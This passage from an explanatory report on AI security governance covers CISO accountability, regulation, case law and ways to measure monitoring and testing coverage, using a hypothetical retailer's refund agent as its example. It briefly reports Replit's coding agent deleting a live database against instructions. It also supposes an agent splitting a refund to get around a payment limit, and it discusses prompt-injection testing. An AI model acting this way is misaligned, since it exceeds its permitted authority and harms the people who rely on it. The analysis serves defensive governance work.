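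The data centre where the model runs also has security duties. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft, SP 800-239, that treats data centre security as shared between the operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most of the emphasis on the operator. The retailer does not deal directly with the data centre and depends on the developer to hold it to these duties.

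The division is least settled for incidents. NIST's November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. (SI is the Trump administration's term for AI.) More than 400 people took part in the workshop in May. They stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If the retailer's agent starts paying strangers, the retailer has the refund records, but perhaps only the developer knows that the model changed that morning.

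### Iyer's test for missing owners

Iyer's method for checking a division of work for gaps compares three kinds of team. In a conventional software team, the software always gives the same output for the same input, and people trigger every important action. In a mixed team, AI makes recommendations and people approve anything irreversible. An AI-native team, like the retailer's, runs agents.

Iyer describes how each team handles risk in five parts, which together make up its risk architecture.

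| Part | What it contains | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The accountable role for each component or hand-off | The head of engineering, for model updates |
| Verification | Tests and other checks | The attack tests |
| Triggers | Conditions that raise an alarm | Ten refunds to one bank account in an hour |
| Authority | Who may take which action to contain a problem | The shift manager may stop the agent |
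| Monitoring | The events the team can observe | Refund records and conversation logs |

The next step is to take a possible failure and give the team three scores from 0 to 2. Detection depends on triggers and monitoring: 0 if no alarm can go off, 1 if an alarm gives only indirect or late signs, and 2 if one responds directly to the failure. Containment depends on authority, with 0 if nobody can limit the damage, 1 if somebody can do so partly or by hand, and 2 if somebody can do so directly. Escalation depends on ownership. It scores 0 if nobody clearly owns the problem, 1 if several teams can work out together who does, and 2 if the owner is unambiguous. A total of 0 to 2 counts as low coverage, 3 or 4 as medium, and 5 or 6 as high. ("Coverage" here means how well a team could handle a failure, rather than the share of systems with a control.)

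Iyer's worked example is an unannounced change in a model's output. Suppose the retailer's agent also gives each refund request a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the finance department's payment software blocks anything above 0.8. The agent's team moves to a new version of the model. The average score stays the same, but the scores are more spread out, so the payment software blocks more requests from honest customers.

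Detection gets a 0 because every score is a valid number within the agreed range, so no alarm goes off on either side. Containment gets a 1 because the agent's team can return to the old model by hand once somebody has traced the problem. Escalation gets a 0 because the agent's team sees nothing wrong with its output, and the finance department sees a strange input that it does not own. The total is 1. If the payment software had been built to expect variation, Iyer would raise detection and escalation to 1 each, for a total of 3.

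Across all the failures, Iyer finds five cases of low coverage for the AI-native team and none for the conventional or mixed team. Escalation scored 0 in four of the five. All five cases disappear when Iyer changes only one thing, adding named owners for the tools' promised behaviour, the agent's chains of actions, and the hand-offs to other teams.

These counts are out of four failures for the conventional team, nine for the mixed one and 15 for the AI-native one. Iyer leaves out failures that a team cannot have, such as an agent exceeding its permissions at a company without agents. This is reasonable, but it greatly affects the result. When Iyer scores every team on every failure, the conventional team has the most cases of low coverage.

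The 15 also appear to leave out hand-off failures, like the one with the fraud scores, because Iyer's other groups total exactly 15 failures. Iyer scores the hand-offs separately and finds mostly low coverage when the receiving software treats AI output as certain.

Iyer derived all of these scores from descriptions of teams, without observing real teams at work. The descriptions also build in much of the result, as Iyer acknowledges, because they define AI-native teams partly by their unclear ownership. The finding that AI-native teams have more poorly covered failures held in about 89% of 2,000 simulated trials that varied the descriptions but kept the missing owners. It does not hold once the owners are added. No one has yet shown that real AI-native teams lack these owners. The surveys of executives do not settle this, because a company can have an accountable CIO and still have nobody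 in charge of the hand-off to the payment software.

Iyer supports the premise with six public incidents and a panel of three senior engineering managers. In one incident, in 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Six chosen cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often teams lack owners. The managers recognised the framework's categories and failures in 90 of 94 ratings, which suggests that the failures are realistic. Only one of the three managers ran a team that ships agents.

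The scoring also overrates ownership, because it adds the three scores together and a clear owner can make up for a missing alarm. If the retailer named an unambiguous owner for the fraud scores, escalation would rise from 0 to 2 and the total from 1 to 3, which counts as medium coverage, even though the owner would be accountable for a failure that nobody could detect.

Iyer's practical advice avoids this problem by pairing each owner with an alarm and the power to act. For hand-offs, the owner has a monitor on the spread of the output and the authority to correct whatever the receiving team has already done with it. The retailer should add a row for hand-offs to its chart. Iyer wants the owner "jointly named" by the two teams, which fits the rule of one accountable person only if they agree on a single name. The head of engineering is the obvious choice if she runs both systems. Otherwise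 the CIO may have to pick someone.

The more thorough fix is to rebuild the receiving software to handle variation. Two of Iyer's three managers said they wanted this but did not expect it to happen.

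## What is a chief information security officer already accountable for, and does AI fit?

A CISO is normally accountable for a company's security programme, which covers security rules, monitoring and the response to attacks. Other people own most of the systems the programme protects. Companies had arrangements for managing this division of responsibility long before they used AI agents, and most of AI security fits those arrangements. They work less well when an AI system does harm without an attacker, or when another executive decides what the system may do.

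Many large organisations don't have a CISO. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Only 49% of the organisations had the role, up from 31% in 2023. Some of the others presumably give the work to someone with a different title.

### Reporting lines and the three lines model

CISOs often report to the CIO, though some report to the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the general counsel. A CISO who works for the CIO is close to the engineers she needs to influence, but her manager also has to deliver systems on time. AI makes this conflict worse when the CIO is also accountable for AI governance, because a CISO who objects to the customer service agent is then objecting to her manager's project. In Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), Stephen Davis, CISO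 at the manufacturer Hubbell, describes a secondary reporting line to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. A CISO with such a line can appeal when the CIO overrules her objection.

The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020, is the usual way to describe who manages risk and who checks that work. The first line is the teams that run a product and own its risks. The second line is functions such as compliance and risk management, which set limits, give advice and challenge the product teams' decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board so that it can criticise the rest of the organisation.

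At the online retailer, the heads of product and engineering are in the first line. The head of product signs risk acceptances for the agent because she owns its risks. The CISO is harder to place. Her team does second-line work when it writes the central rules for agents and checks that product teams follow them. But it also watches the logs and runs the attack tests, which are controls that somebody else ought to check.

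Large banks often solve this by leaving the controls with the CISO and having a separate technology risk team under the chief risk officer challenge them. The retailer has five security staff, too few to split this way. The three lines model allows one team to do both first-line and second-line work, provided internal audit stays independent. An auditor at the retailer could check whether last quarter's attack tests included any attack that was likely to succeed.

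The board decides how much risk the company will take and asks whether management is staying within that limit, but it doesn't approve individual agents. This works only if someone has stated the limit. The CISO of a large Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations nobody has clearly defined the appetite for cyber risk or how to calculate it. At such a company, the head of product who has to accept a possible loss of $300,000 a day has no stated limit to compare it with.

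### What the law requires

Four sets of rules show how differently regulators assign accountability for security.

| Rules | Organisations covered | Who answers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rules, 2023 | Companies that file public reports in the US | The company | Disclose material incidents; describe the board's and management's roles every year |
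| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation, amended 2023 | Banks, insurers and other firms that the state's financial regulator licenses | The CISO, the highest-ranking executive and the board | The CISO reports to the board; the CISO and top executive sign a yearly compliance filing; the board oversees the programme |
| NIS2, an EU directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and online marketplaces | The management body | Approve security measures, oversee them and take training |
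| DORA, an EU regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | The management body | Bear ultimate responsibility for technology risk |

The SEC's rules apply to the retailer if its shares trade in the US, and NIS2 probably applies if it lets other traders sell to EU customers through its site. New York's regulation and DORA would apply to it only if it ran a regulated financial business.

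Under the SEC (2023) rules, a company must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Its annual report must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk, and management's role and expertise in handling it. The rules don't require a company to have a CISO, but these descriptions are public, so if a company says its CISO is in charge of AI risk, that should match what she can actually do.

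These rules may not last in their present form. In April, five financial trade associations asked for both the incident rule and the annual description to be rescinded (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). They argued that the descriptions had become boilerplate that still helps attackers, and that the four-day deadline forces companies to disclose attacks while still fighting them. They said investors would still learn of material incidents through older disclosure rules.

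The SEC appears to be reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules line by line, according to a late-November summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). In September, Haughey (2026) listed proposals in *Securities Alert*, none of which would repeal the cyber rules. Haughey thought wider changes to disclosure unlikely before mid-2027 (misprinted as 2017 in the article). Companies can therefore expect to follow the existing rules in their next annual reports.

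New York's regulation gives the CISO the most explicit personal role of the four. She must report to the board in writing at least once a year and raise significant problems promptly. She and the highest-ranking executive must also sign a yearly filing that either certifies that the firm materially complied or acknowledges that it did not. The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it and confirm that management has provided sufficient resources. Since November 2025, firms have also had to keep an inventory of their information systems that records an owner for each.

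The state's regulator explained how this applies to AI in an October 2024 letter. It added no new requirements, but told firms to include their own and their suppliers' use of AI in the risk assessments they already carry out. It also suggested watching for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract private data, and blocking staff queries that would expose such data to a public AI tool. A bank's CISO who certifies compliance therefore can't leave shadow AI to someone else.

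EU law places responsibility above the CISO. Under NIS2, members of the management body must approve and oversee security measures, and national law must allow them to be held liable for breaching that duty. Details vary because each country must write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. DORA, which has applied directly in all member states since January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to separate technology risk management, control functions and internal audit according to the three lines model or an equivalent. Neither law names the CISO as the person who answers to the regulator.

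### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating a 2014 data breach at the company. A second breach followed in October 2016. According to *USA v. Sullivan*, the appeal court's opinion (McKeown, 2025), hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

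Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000. Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, when some of it was not. He later told a new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

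A jury convicted Uber's former security officer of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined to review them in June 2026.

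The jury convicted Sullivan for concealment, not for failing to prevent the breach. A CISO who writes down that the retailer's agent can be fooled, and reports this to the people who have to decide, is not in Sullivan's position if someone later fools the agent.

The opinion weakens the defence that reporting was someone else's job. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to report to the FTC. The court didn't decide whether a conviction required such a duty, because Uber had one and any jury that convicted him on this evidence would also have found that he caused Uber to breach it. The retailer's RACI chart makes the general counsel accountable for reporting incidents outside the company, but that would not protect a CISO who deliberately kept the facts from the general counsel to obstruct an investigation.

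The court also held that the agreement could not make the hackers' access lawful after the fact. A company such as the retailer can authorise outsiders in advance to test its AI systems by attacking them. But if a stranger breaks into the retailer's order system through the agent and then offers to explain how for a fee, a contract signed afterwards does not make the break-in an authorised test.

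### SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks. Russian intelligence operatives inserted code into its updates in an attack that the company discovered in December 2020, and about 18,000 customers used the compromised software. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. According to *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds And CISO* (Knowles, 2025), the agency had never before brought cybersecurity enforcement claims against an individual.

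In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" that the company had posted on its website beforehand. The judge found it plausible that the statement was misleading about access controls and passwords. The judge also let the fraud claims against Brown continue, because the SEC had alleged enough about his state of mind and his part in promoting the statement.

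The SEC dropped the case with prejudice in November 2025, so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had broken the law.

CISOs have less to fear from the SEC than they did in 2023, but Knowles warns that private investors can still use a company's cyber disclosures in fraud suits. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reports that lawyers still expected scrutiny from the agency. Companies also had to give specific details about AI threats they were still trying to understand.

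The danger for a CISO who signs off AI risk is that a public claim will contradict an internal document. Suppose the retailer promises on its website that its agent can see only the customer's own orders, but the CISO's written opinion, attached to the risk acceptance, records that one of the four order systems doesn't enforce this. The SEC used SolarWinds' internal communications as evidence that the company and Brown knew of weaknesses, and an investor's lawyer could use the opinion in the same way. A vaguer opinion would be less useful as evidence, but it wouldn't make the agent safer. The CISO should instead check public claims about AI against the risk acceptances on file, and refuse to approve any claim that doesn't match them.

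### Where AI fits the CISO's job

CISOs already set the rules for accounts, and an AI agent's login is an account. A support worker who pastes a complaint into a free chatbot leaks data in much the same way as one who sends it to a private email address. The company that provides the model is a supplier, and the CISO already has reason to examine suppliers' security. When hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools as a step towards a theft, the company needed people to notice the intrusion, cut off access and rebuild the affected systems, as it would after any other intrusion.

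CISOs also oversee work that other people do. In Splunk's survey, 85% said they oversee secure software development, although engineers write the software. Rules for building AI agents extend this oversight.

The fit is worse when a system does harm without a break-in. Suppose the retailer's agent misreads the returns page and tells 2,000 customers that they can't send back sale items. Every login is valid and no data has leaked. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or the information in them. It has said that accidents can count, so an agent that shows one customer another's address has caused a security incident even if no one attacked it. The wrong advice about returns is instead a product failure, and the head of product should answer for it.

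Some cases fall in between. Suppose a customer asks for $300 back, and the agent meets the request by sending three refunds of $100. The code allows each payment, but nobody meant the agent to pay $300. Engineering can say that the limit worked as written, and security can say that there was no attack. The retailer's chart makes the head of engineering accountable for permissions, so she should answer for a limit that the agent can get around simply by splitting a refund. The security team should still handle the response, because the staff on duty can't know at the start whether an attacker is involved.

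Product teams can also change how an agent behaves by editing its instructions. To reduce complaints, a product manager might tell the agent to believe customers who say their parcel never came. This makes the agent much easier to cheat, but security teams usually wouldn't review the edit because it changes no code, login or permission. The CISO can treat instructions like code, logging every version and automatically running the attack tests after each edit. She is then accountable for making sure the tests run, and the head of product is accountable for the wording. Existing accountability can cover this case if the company changes its procedures.

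A chief AI officer is a more serious complication, because decision rights move to that role. If the chief AI officer chooses the models and approves their uses, the CISO may have to answer for a breach in a system she had no power to refuse. The role also fits badly into the three lines model. Companies may hire a chief AI officer to spread the use of AI, which is first-line work, and then ask the same person to decide which uses are too risky, which is second-line work.

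### Accountability without authority

Surveys by three vendors suggest that CISOs already answer for more than they control: one that Fastly commissioned for its 2026 security report, one in Splunk's report, and Proofpoint's yearly survey (2026). Fastly's *AI-First Businesses are Paying an “AI Speed Tax”* describes the method of its survey.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
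|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly | 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations, late 2025 | 73% say the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach; 43% say ownership is clear and 43% say it is not | Cloud services and protection for web applications |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs in nine countries, July and August 2025 | 78% worry about their own liability for incidents, up from 56% a year earlier | Security monitoring software |
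| Proofpoint | 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, May 2026 | 79% are expected to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise | Security software for email, data and AI agents |

The two 43% figures come from an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. Since 73% of Fastly's respondents named the CISO as accountable and 43% called ownership unclear, at least 16% must have done both. The two answers are compatible, because people at a company may know who will be blamed for a breach but not who should shut down the affected system. According to the same article, IT operations take part in managing incidents at 69% of organisations and cybersecurity teams at 64%.

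Fastly asked about breaches in general, and its respondents were not all CISOs. Some would share the blame if the CISO didn't take it, which may have raised the 73%. Still, fewer than a fifth of CISOs told IANS that they are accountable for AI governance, which is far below Fastly's figure. If both figures are roughly right, many companies let the CIO or someone else decide which agents to run but hold the CISO responsible when one leaks data.

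Confusion about who owns incidents seems to be greater at companies that rely heavily on AI. Fastly reports it at 51% of "AI-first" businesses, which built AI into their main processes from the outset. The figure for other businesses is 23%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AI-first businesses also took 80 days longer to recover from incidents, but confusion didn't necessarily cause the delay. They were more likely to say that attackers had exploited AI in their latest incident (44% against 6%), and such incidents may take longer to fix.

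In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations had changed their policies in response to the CISO's growing accountability. The changes included more legal support for security staff (45%) and closer scrutiny of security disclosures (42%). Those measures address the problems in the Sullivan and SolarWinds cases, but they don't give a CISO any say over whether the retailer's agent can pay refunds.

Splunk's figure measures how worried CISOs are, and their worry may be greater than the legal risk. The survey took place before the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, and neither that case nor Sullivan's ended with a court punishing a security chief because their company was breached. The worry can still do damage if it leads CISOs to block useful systems or put less in writing.

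Proofpoint's figure is partly a forecast, since it concerns the next two years according to one passage in the announcement. (That passage gives 78% instead of 79%.) In the same survey, 86% of CISOs said their controls effectively reduce the risks from AI, online software and modern ways of working. They may be overconfident, or the shortage may be mostly in the future. Either way, the 79% doesn't mean eight in ten companies have inadequate AI security today.

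All three sponsors gain if readers conclude that CISOs are overstretched. Fastly's interest is unusually clear because its blog post argues that companies have given CISOs more accountability without more control, then recommends Fastly's own products. The argument is sound, but a tool that filters web traffic can't give a CISO the right to delay a launch. The surveys are better evidence that a gap between accountability and control exists than of its exact size.

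### Should the CISO own AI security?

One answer is that the CISO should own AI security outright, because the CISO's team already has monitoring and on-call staff and regularly practises for emergencies. Attackers move between AI and ordinary systems, so having a single owner also avoids arguments over who is responsible for an incident. Splunk goes further and calls CISOs the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations, because 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. As the comparison with IANS showed, that figure includes CISOs who have only a share of the work.

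But outright ownership by the CISO gives the product team a reason to take chances if the team can widen the agent's powers and she can only object. Giving her a veto over every change would fix that, but it would bring back the delays of a central security team and make her the judge of commercial questions, such as whether faster refunds are worth some fraud. Patrick Joyce, resident CISO at Proofpoint, told Cybersecurity Dive that CISOs "can't own the risk alone". Outright ownership makes most sense at a small company where the CISO is the only executive who understands the systems and the chief executive will back her.

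Under a second arrangement, the CISO sets the rules and checks them, while product owners carry the risk. Deloitte, which sells advice on cyber risk, recommends a version in which each significant use of AI has a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and a written list of who may approve, pause or restrict it. The CISO helps define the controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". This follows the three lines model and leaves the risk with someone who can change the product. The three owners could blame one another, but Deloitte also says that having one accountable owner can make clear who is ultimately responsible. The business owner is the natural choice for that role.

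Product owners may sign anything, and critics can also point out that the CISO will be blamed for a breach whatever the paperwork says, as 73% of Fastly's respondents would expect. Oversight may also be weak, since only 11% of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey called legal, compliance and risk functions critical to achieving their objectives. These are good reasons to let the CISO take an objection to the board, in addition to her team's power to stop an agent.

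The remaining option is to share AI security with a chief AI officer. Someone who understands how models behave may spot problems that a security team would miss, such as an update that makes an agent more likely to follow instructions from strangers. CISOs also seem to favour shared responsibility. In Splunk's survey, 62% said joint accountability with other executives brings the most value for key security initiatives, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 62% of Fastly's respondents thought shared responsibility speeds up the response to incidents. But these are opinions about cooperation in general, and neither survey compared companies with and without a chief AI officer.

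Joint accountability for the same outcome also recreates the problem a RACI chart exists to prevent. The two executives would do better to divide the responsibilities. The chief AI officer could answer for the choice of models and whether agents behave well within their permissions, and the CISO for the central security rules, attack tests, monitoring and incident response. Product owners would still accept the risk of their own agents.

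For most companies large enough to have separate product owners, the second arrangement looks best, with the CISO fully accountable for her own team's security work. No survey has compared breach rates under the three arrangements, so this judgement rests on the principle that accountability should match authority. A company with a chief AI officer can use the same arrangement if it decides in advance what happens when that officer wants an agent running and the CISO wants it stopped. The agent should stay off until the chief executive has heard both of them.

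## What does coverage measure, and how can it mislead?

A CISO who is responsible for monitoring and attack tests needs to know how much of the company's AI is monitored and tested. Coverage is the number of systems that have a given control, test or monitor, divided by the number that should have it. If all ten of the online retailer's AI systems should be monitored and its security team watches the logs of six, its monitoring coverage is 60%.

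NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) classes coverage figures as implementation measures, which track how far an organisation has put its controls in place. It treats measures of how well the controls work, called effectiveness measures, as a separate type. NIST suggests recording each measure's scope, formula and data source, along with who owns, collects and reviews the data. Where possible, the collector should be someone other than the owner, to avoid a conflict of interest. These records matter because coverage is a simple division, so nearly all the room for error lies in deciding what to count.

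### Five kinds of coverage

| Kind | Above the line | Below the line | Natural owner | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | AI systems on the register that someone has rechecked this quarter | All AI systems in use, including unknown ones | CISO | The register, compared with network logs and expense records |
| Controls | Systems on which one particular control is active | Systems that need this control | Head of engineering | Code and live settings |
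| Monitoring | Systems whose logs reach security staff and can set off an alarm | All AI systems in use | CISO | Log storage and alarm records |
| Adversarial testing | Systems whose current version has gone through the attack tests | Systems that read untrusted material or can take actions | CISO | Test reports, matched to version numbers |
| Accounts used by agents | Agents with their own login, a named owner and recently reviewed permissions | All agents, plus retired ones whose logins still work | Head of engineering | The company's directory of accounts |

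The owners are taken from the retailer's RACI chart. So that owners don't collect their own figures, the security team could collect engineering's and internal audit could collect the CISO's.

Each control needs its own coverage fraction. Only systems that can spend money need a spending limit, so the denominator for that control should exclude a tool that summarises meetings. In a single average across all controls, high coverage of a common control, such as a login page, would also offset the absence of another control on systems that need it.

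Testing coverage should sometimes fall even though nobody at the retailer has changed anything. For example, after the developer's update in May, the customer service agent should not have counted as tested until the security team reran the attacks. A team that counts every system it has ever tested will miss the drop in coverage.

Accounts are the hardest to count, because many agents don't have their own. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by Aembit, which sells access management for agents. At 43% of organisations, agents use shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under human identities. An agent that uses a support worker's login appears in the directory as a support worker, and three agents that share a login appear as one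 agent. The table therefore counts agents rather than accounts.

The same survey shows that companies have not settled on who is responsible for agents' identity and access: 28% of respondents named security leads, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and only 9% the identity and access management team.

### The IANS benchmark

The broadest recent figures on these controls come from the *AI Security 1H 2026 Benchmark Report*, which IANS and Artico Search published in July. It draws on IANS's survey of 113 CISOs in April and May. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives the main results.

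| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Keep a formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Periodically recheck their AI inventory | 23% |
| Log and monitor prompts | 31% |
| Detect and defend against prompt injection | 19% |
| Use AI-specific adversarial testing | 16% |
| Filter outputs or apply guardrails to responses | 15% |
| Keep a separate inventory of non-human accounts | 21% |
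| Include non-human accounts in access reviews | 14% |

These percentages are the shares of organisations that have a practice, not the coverage within any one organisation. The retailer would count towards the 31% even if it logged prompts only for its customer service agent and not for its nine other AI systems, a coverage of 10%. If the CISOs answered accurately, the average coverage across these organisations is at most 31%, because the other 69% log no prompts. If the organisations that log prompts do so for half of their systems, the average is below 16%.

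60% of the organisations have a register, but only 23% periodically recheck their inventory, so at least 37% have a register and don't recheck. A register that nobody rechecks slowly goes out of date, and both numbers in a coverage fraction may come from it.

About 71% of the organisations have not tested their AI systems adversarially, and 37% say it isn't currently a priority. The other 29% have, which is more than the 16% who use AI-specific adversarial testing. Some companies probably ran a test once without making it a regular practice, and some may have counted ordinary security tests that happened to include an AI system. The 29% is close to the third of CISOs who told HackerOne they test their AI this way.

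With 113 respondents, chance could move most of these figures by seven to nine points, so the order of the 19%, 16% and 15% figures is not reliable. The survey also leaves out companies without a CISO, which probably have fewer of these controls.

### The unknown denominator

A company can't simply count all its AI systems, as it can the ones it monitors, because it doesn't know about some of them. The retailer's register lacks the support worker's free chatbot, and may also lack an AI feature that a supplier switched on in software bought years ago. If the retailer calculates coverage as a share of the systems on its register, the figure will be too high.

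Many companies have found systems they did not know about. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year and 68% were highly confident in their visibility of the agents they run, so at least half must have said both. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing agents, funded the survey.

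A team that has just found three unknown agents has some reason to think its searches work, so this is less contradictory than it looks. The announcement's title states that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, which goes beyond the result, because an agent is no longer unknown once someone has found it. The finding that 41% made such discoveries more than once is better evidence of a lasting problem. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some of the agents they found may have been old ones that still had working logins.

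CISOs sound less confident when asked about all uses of AI. Pentera, which sells security testing, surveyed 300 US security leaders and found that 67% reported limited visibility of how their organisations use AI, while none reported full visibility. A Pentera director wrote the article describing the survey, *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026). Even allowing for the vendor source, it would be odd for a CISO to claim full visibility, because anyone can easily open a chatbot in a browser.

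An audit of a real inventory is better evidence than either survey. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventory of the US tax agency, the IRS. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the inventory had 126 active entries in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Some of the growth was new AI, but 43 of the projects added in 2023 or later had started before August 2022. Counting those 43, the August 2022 inventory listed only about a fifth of the AI projects then under way. Officials blamed some of the delays in listing projects on changing rules about what to include.

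The 2025 inventory also had gaps. It left out AI tools that outside contractors supplied to the agency's criminal investigators, who have since said they planned to add seven entries. These would raise the total by only about 6%, but federal guidance presumes that several types of law enforcement AI are high-impact. The IRS also left out the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. Nobody had searched thousands of contract documents for other examples. Earlier that year, the agency had suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because of staff cuts.

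Other agencies have this problem too. In GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks*, Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's cybersecurity work, says agency officials had little confidence in the totals they reported because suppliers were adding AI to existing products, sometimes automatically.

Automated discovery helps with this. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes a page that lists the agents, models and other AI applications its tools have found, with details such as the sensitivity of the data each one handles. But such tools may miss AI used on a phone over a mobile network or on a supplier's own servers. In the IANS survey, 56% of organisations used web filtering or similar tools to detect and block unauthorised AI, but only 29% regularly reviewed device or network logs for signs of AI use.

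The retailer could adopt a practice from the US government's general security reporting. *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists each agency's own count of its hardware alongside the average number of devices that automated scans discover, with a separate line for "unknown" devices. A large gap between the two counts suggests that percentages based on the agency's own list are too high.

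### Estimating how many tools are missing

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably took about half of the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the number of animals caught both times. It notes that the method has other uses, including estimating the number of faults in a large body of software.

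The retailer's security team can use two lists of AI tools as the two catches. Suppose network logs show 80 tools, expense records show 50, and 40 appear in both. The logs therefore contain 40 of the 50 tools in the expense records, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of all the tools in use, and that comes to 80 tools, the total is 100:

80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The two lists together name 90 different tools (80 + 50 − 40), so the formula adds ten that neither list shows.

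Suppose the register lists 60 tools and the security team logs the prompts of 45 of them. Reported coverage is 45/60, or 75%, but estimated true coverage is 45/100, or 45%. An executive who distrusts the estimate can count only the 90 tools on the lists, but coverage is then still only 50%. Someone also has to decide whether the denominator should include a tool that one employee opened once.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a tool on one list is no more or less likely than any other tool to be on the second. Usually, though, a tool on one list is more likely to be on the second. For example, a tool that 200 people use leaves more traffic in the network logs, and someone is also more likely to have claimed a subscription for it. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula gives too small a total.

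Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe and chronic cases are more likely to reach the official list. If the same cases tend to appear on both lists, the estimated total is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is. The retailer's true coverage is therefore probably below 45%.

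A made-up breakdown of the same 80, 50 and 40 tools shows how large the error can be.

| Tools | In network logs | In expense records | In both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used | 54 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Rarely used | 26 | 10 | 4 | 65 |
| All | 80 | 50 | 40 | 125 |

The lists are independent within each row, so the formula gives the correct totals (54 × 40 / 36 = 60, and 26 × 10 / 4 = 65). If the team combines the two groups, the formula gives 100 instead of 125, and coverage appears to be 45% when it is 36%. Splitting the tools by number of users before applying the formula removes some of the bias, although an estimate based on four matches is unreliable.

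The estimated total can also be too high. Staff who work from home may buy tools with a company card and never use them on the company's network, which makes the overlap too small. The team may also miss matches because an expense claim can show the name of a tool's parent company while the network log shows only a web address. If the team misses five of the 40 matches for this reason, the estimate rises to 114.

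A third list lets the retailer check whether the other two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. The retailer could add the record of outside services that staff have signed in to with their work accounts. But more lists don't help much if one supplies entries to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed that the standard models can be seriously biased when one source refers cases directly to another. The retailer would have this problem if it filled its register from the network logs and then used both as lists.

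With only two lists, the team can't check the assumption directly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* makes the same point about deaths at work. The estimate of 100 is therefore too uncertain to be the official denominator, but it is good enough to show that a reported 75% can't be right and that the security team should look for more tools before it buys more monitoring.

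### Weighting by risk

Even with a complete inventory, a meeting summariser counts the same in simple coverage as an agent that pays refunds. Suppose the retailer has ten AI systems and estimates how much an attacker could cost it in a day through each one. The $300,000 estimate for the customer service agent assumes, as before, 3,000 refund conversations a day and no daily limit.

| AI system | Number | Possible loss per day, each | Current version tested adversarially? |
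|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | 1 | $300,000 | No |
| Stock ordering assistant | 1 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Writing and meeting tools | 8 | $5,000 | Yes |

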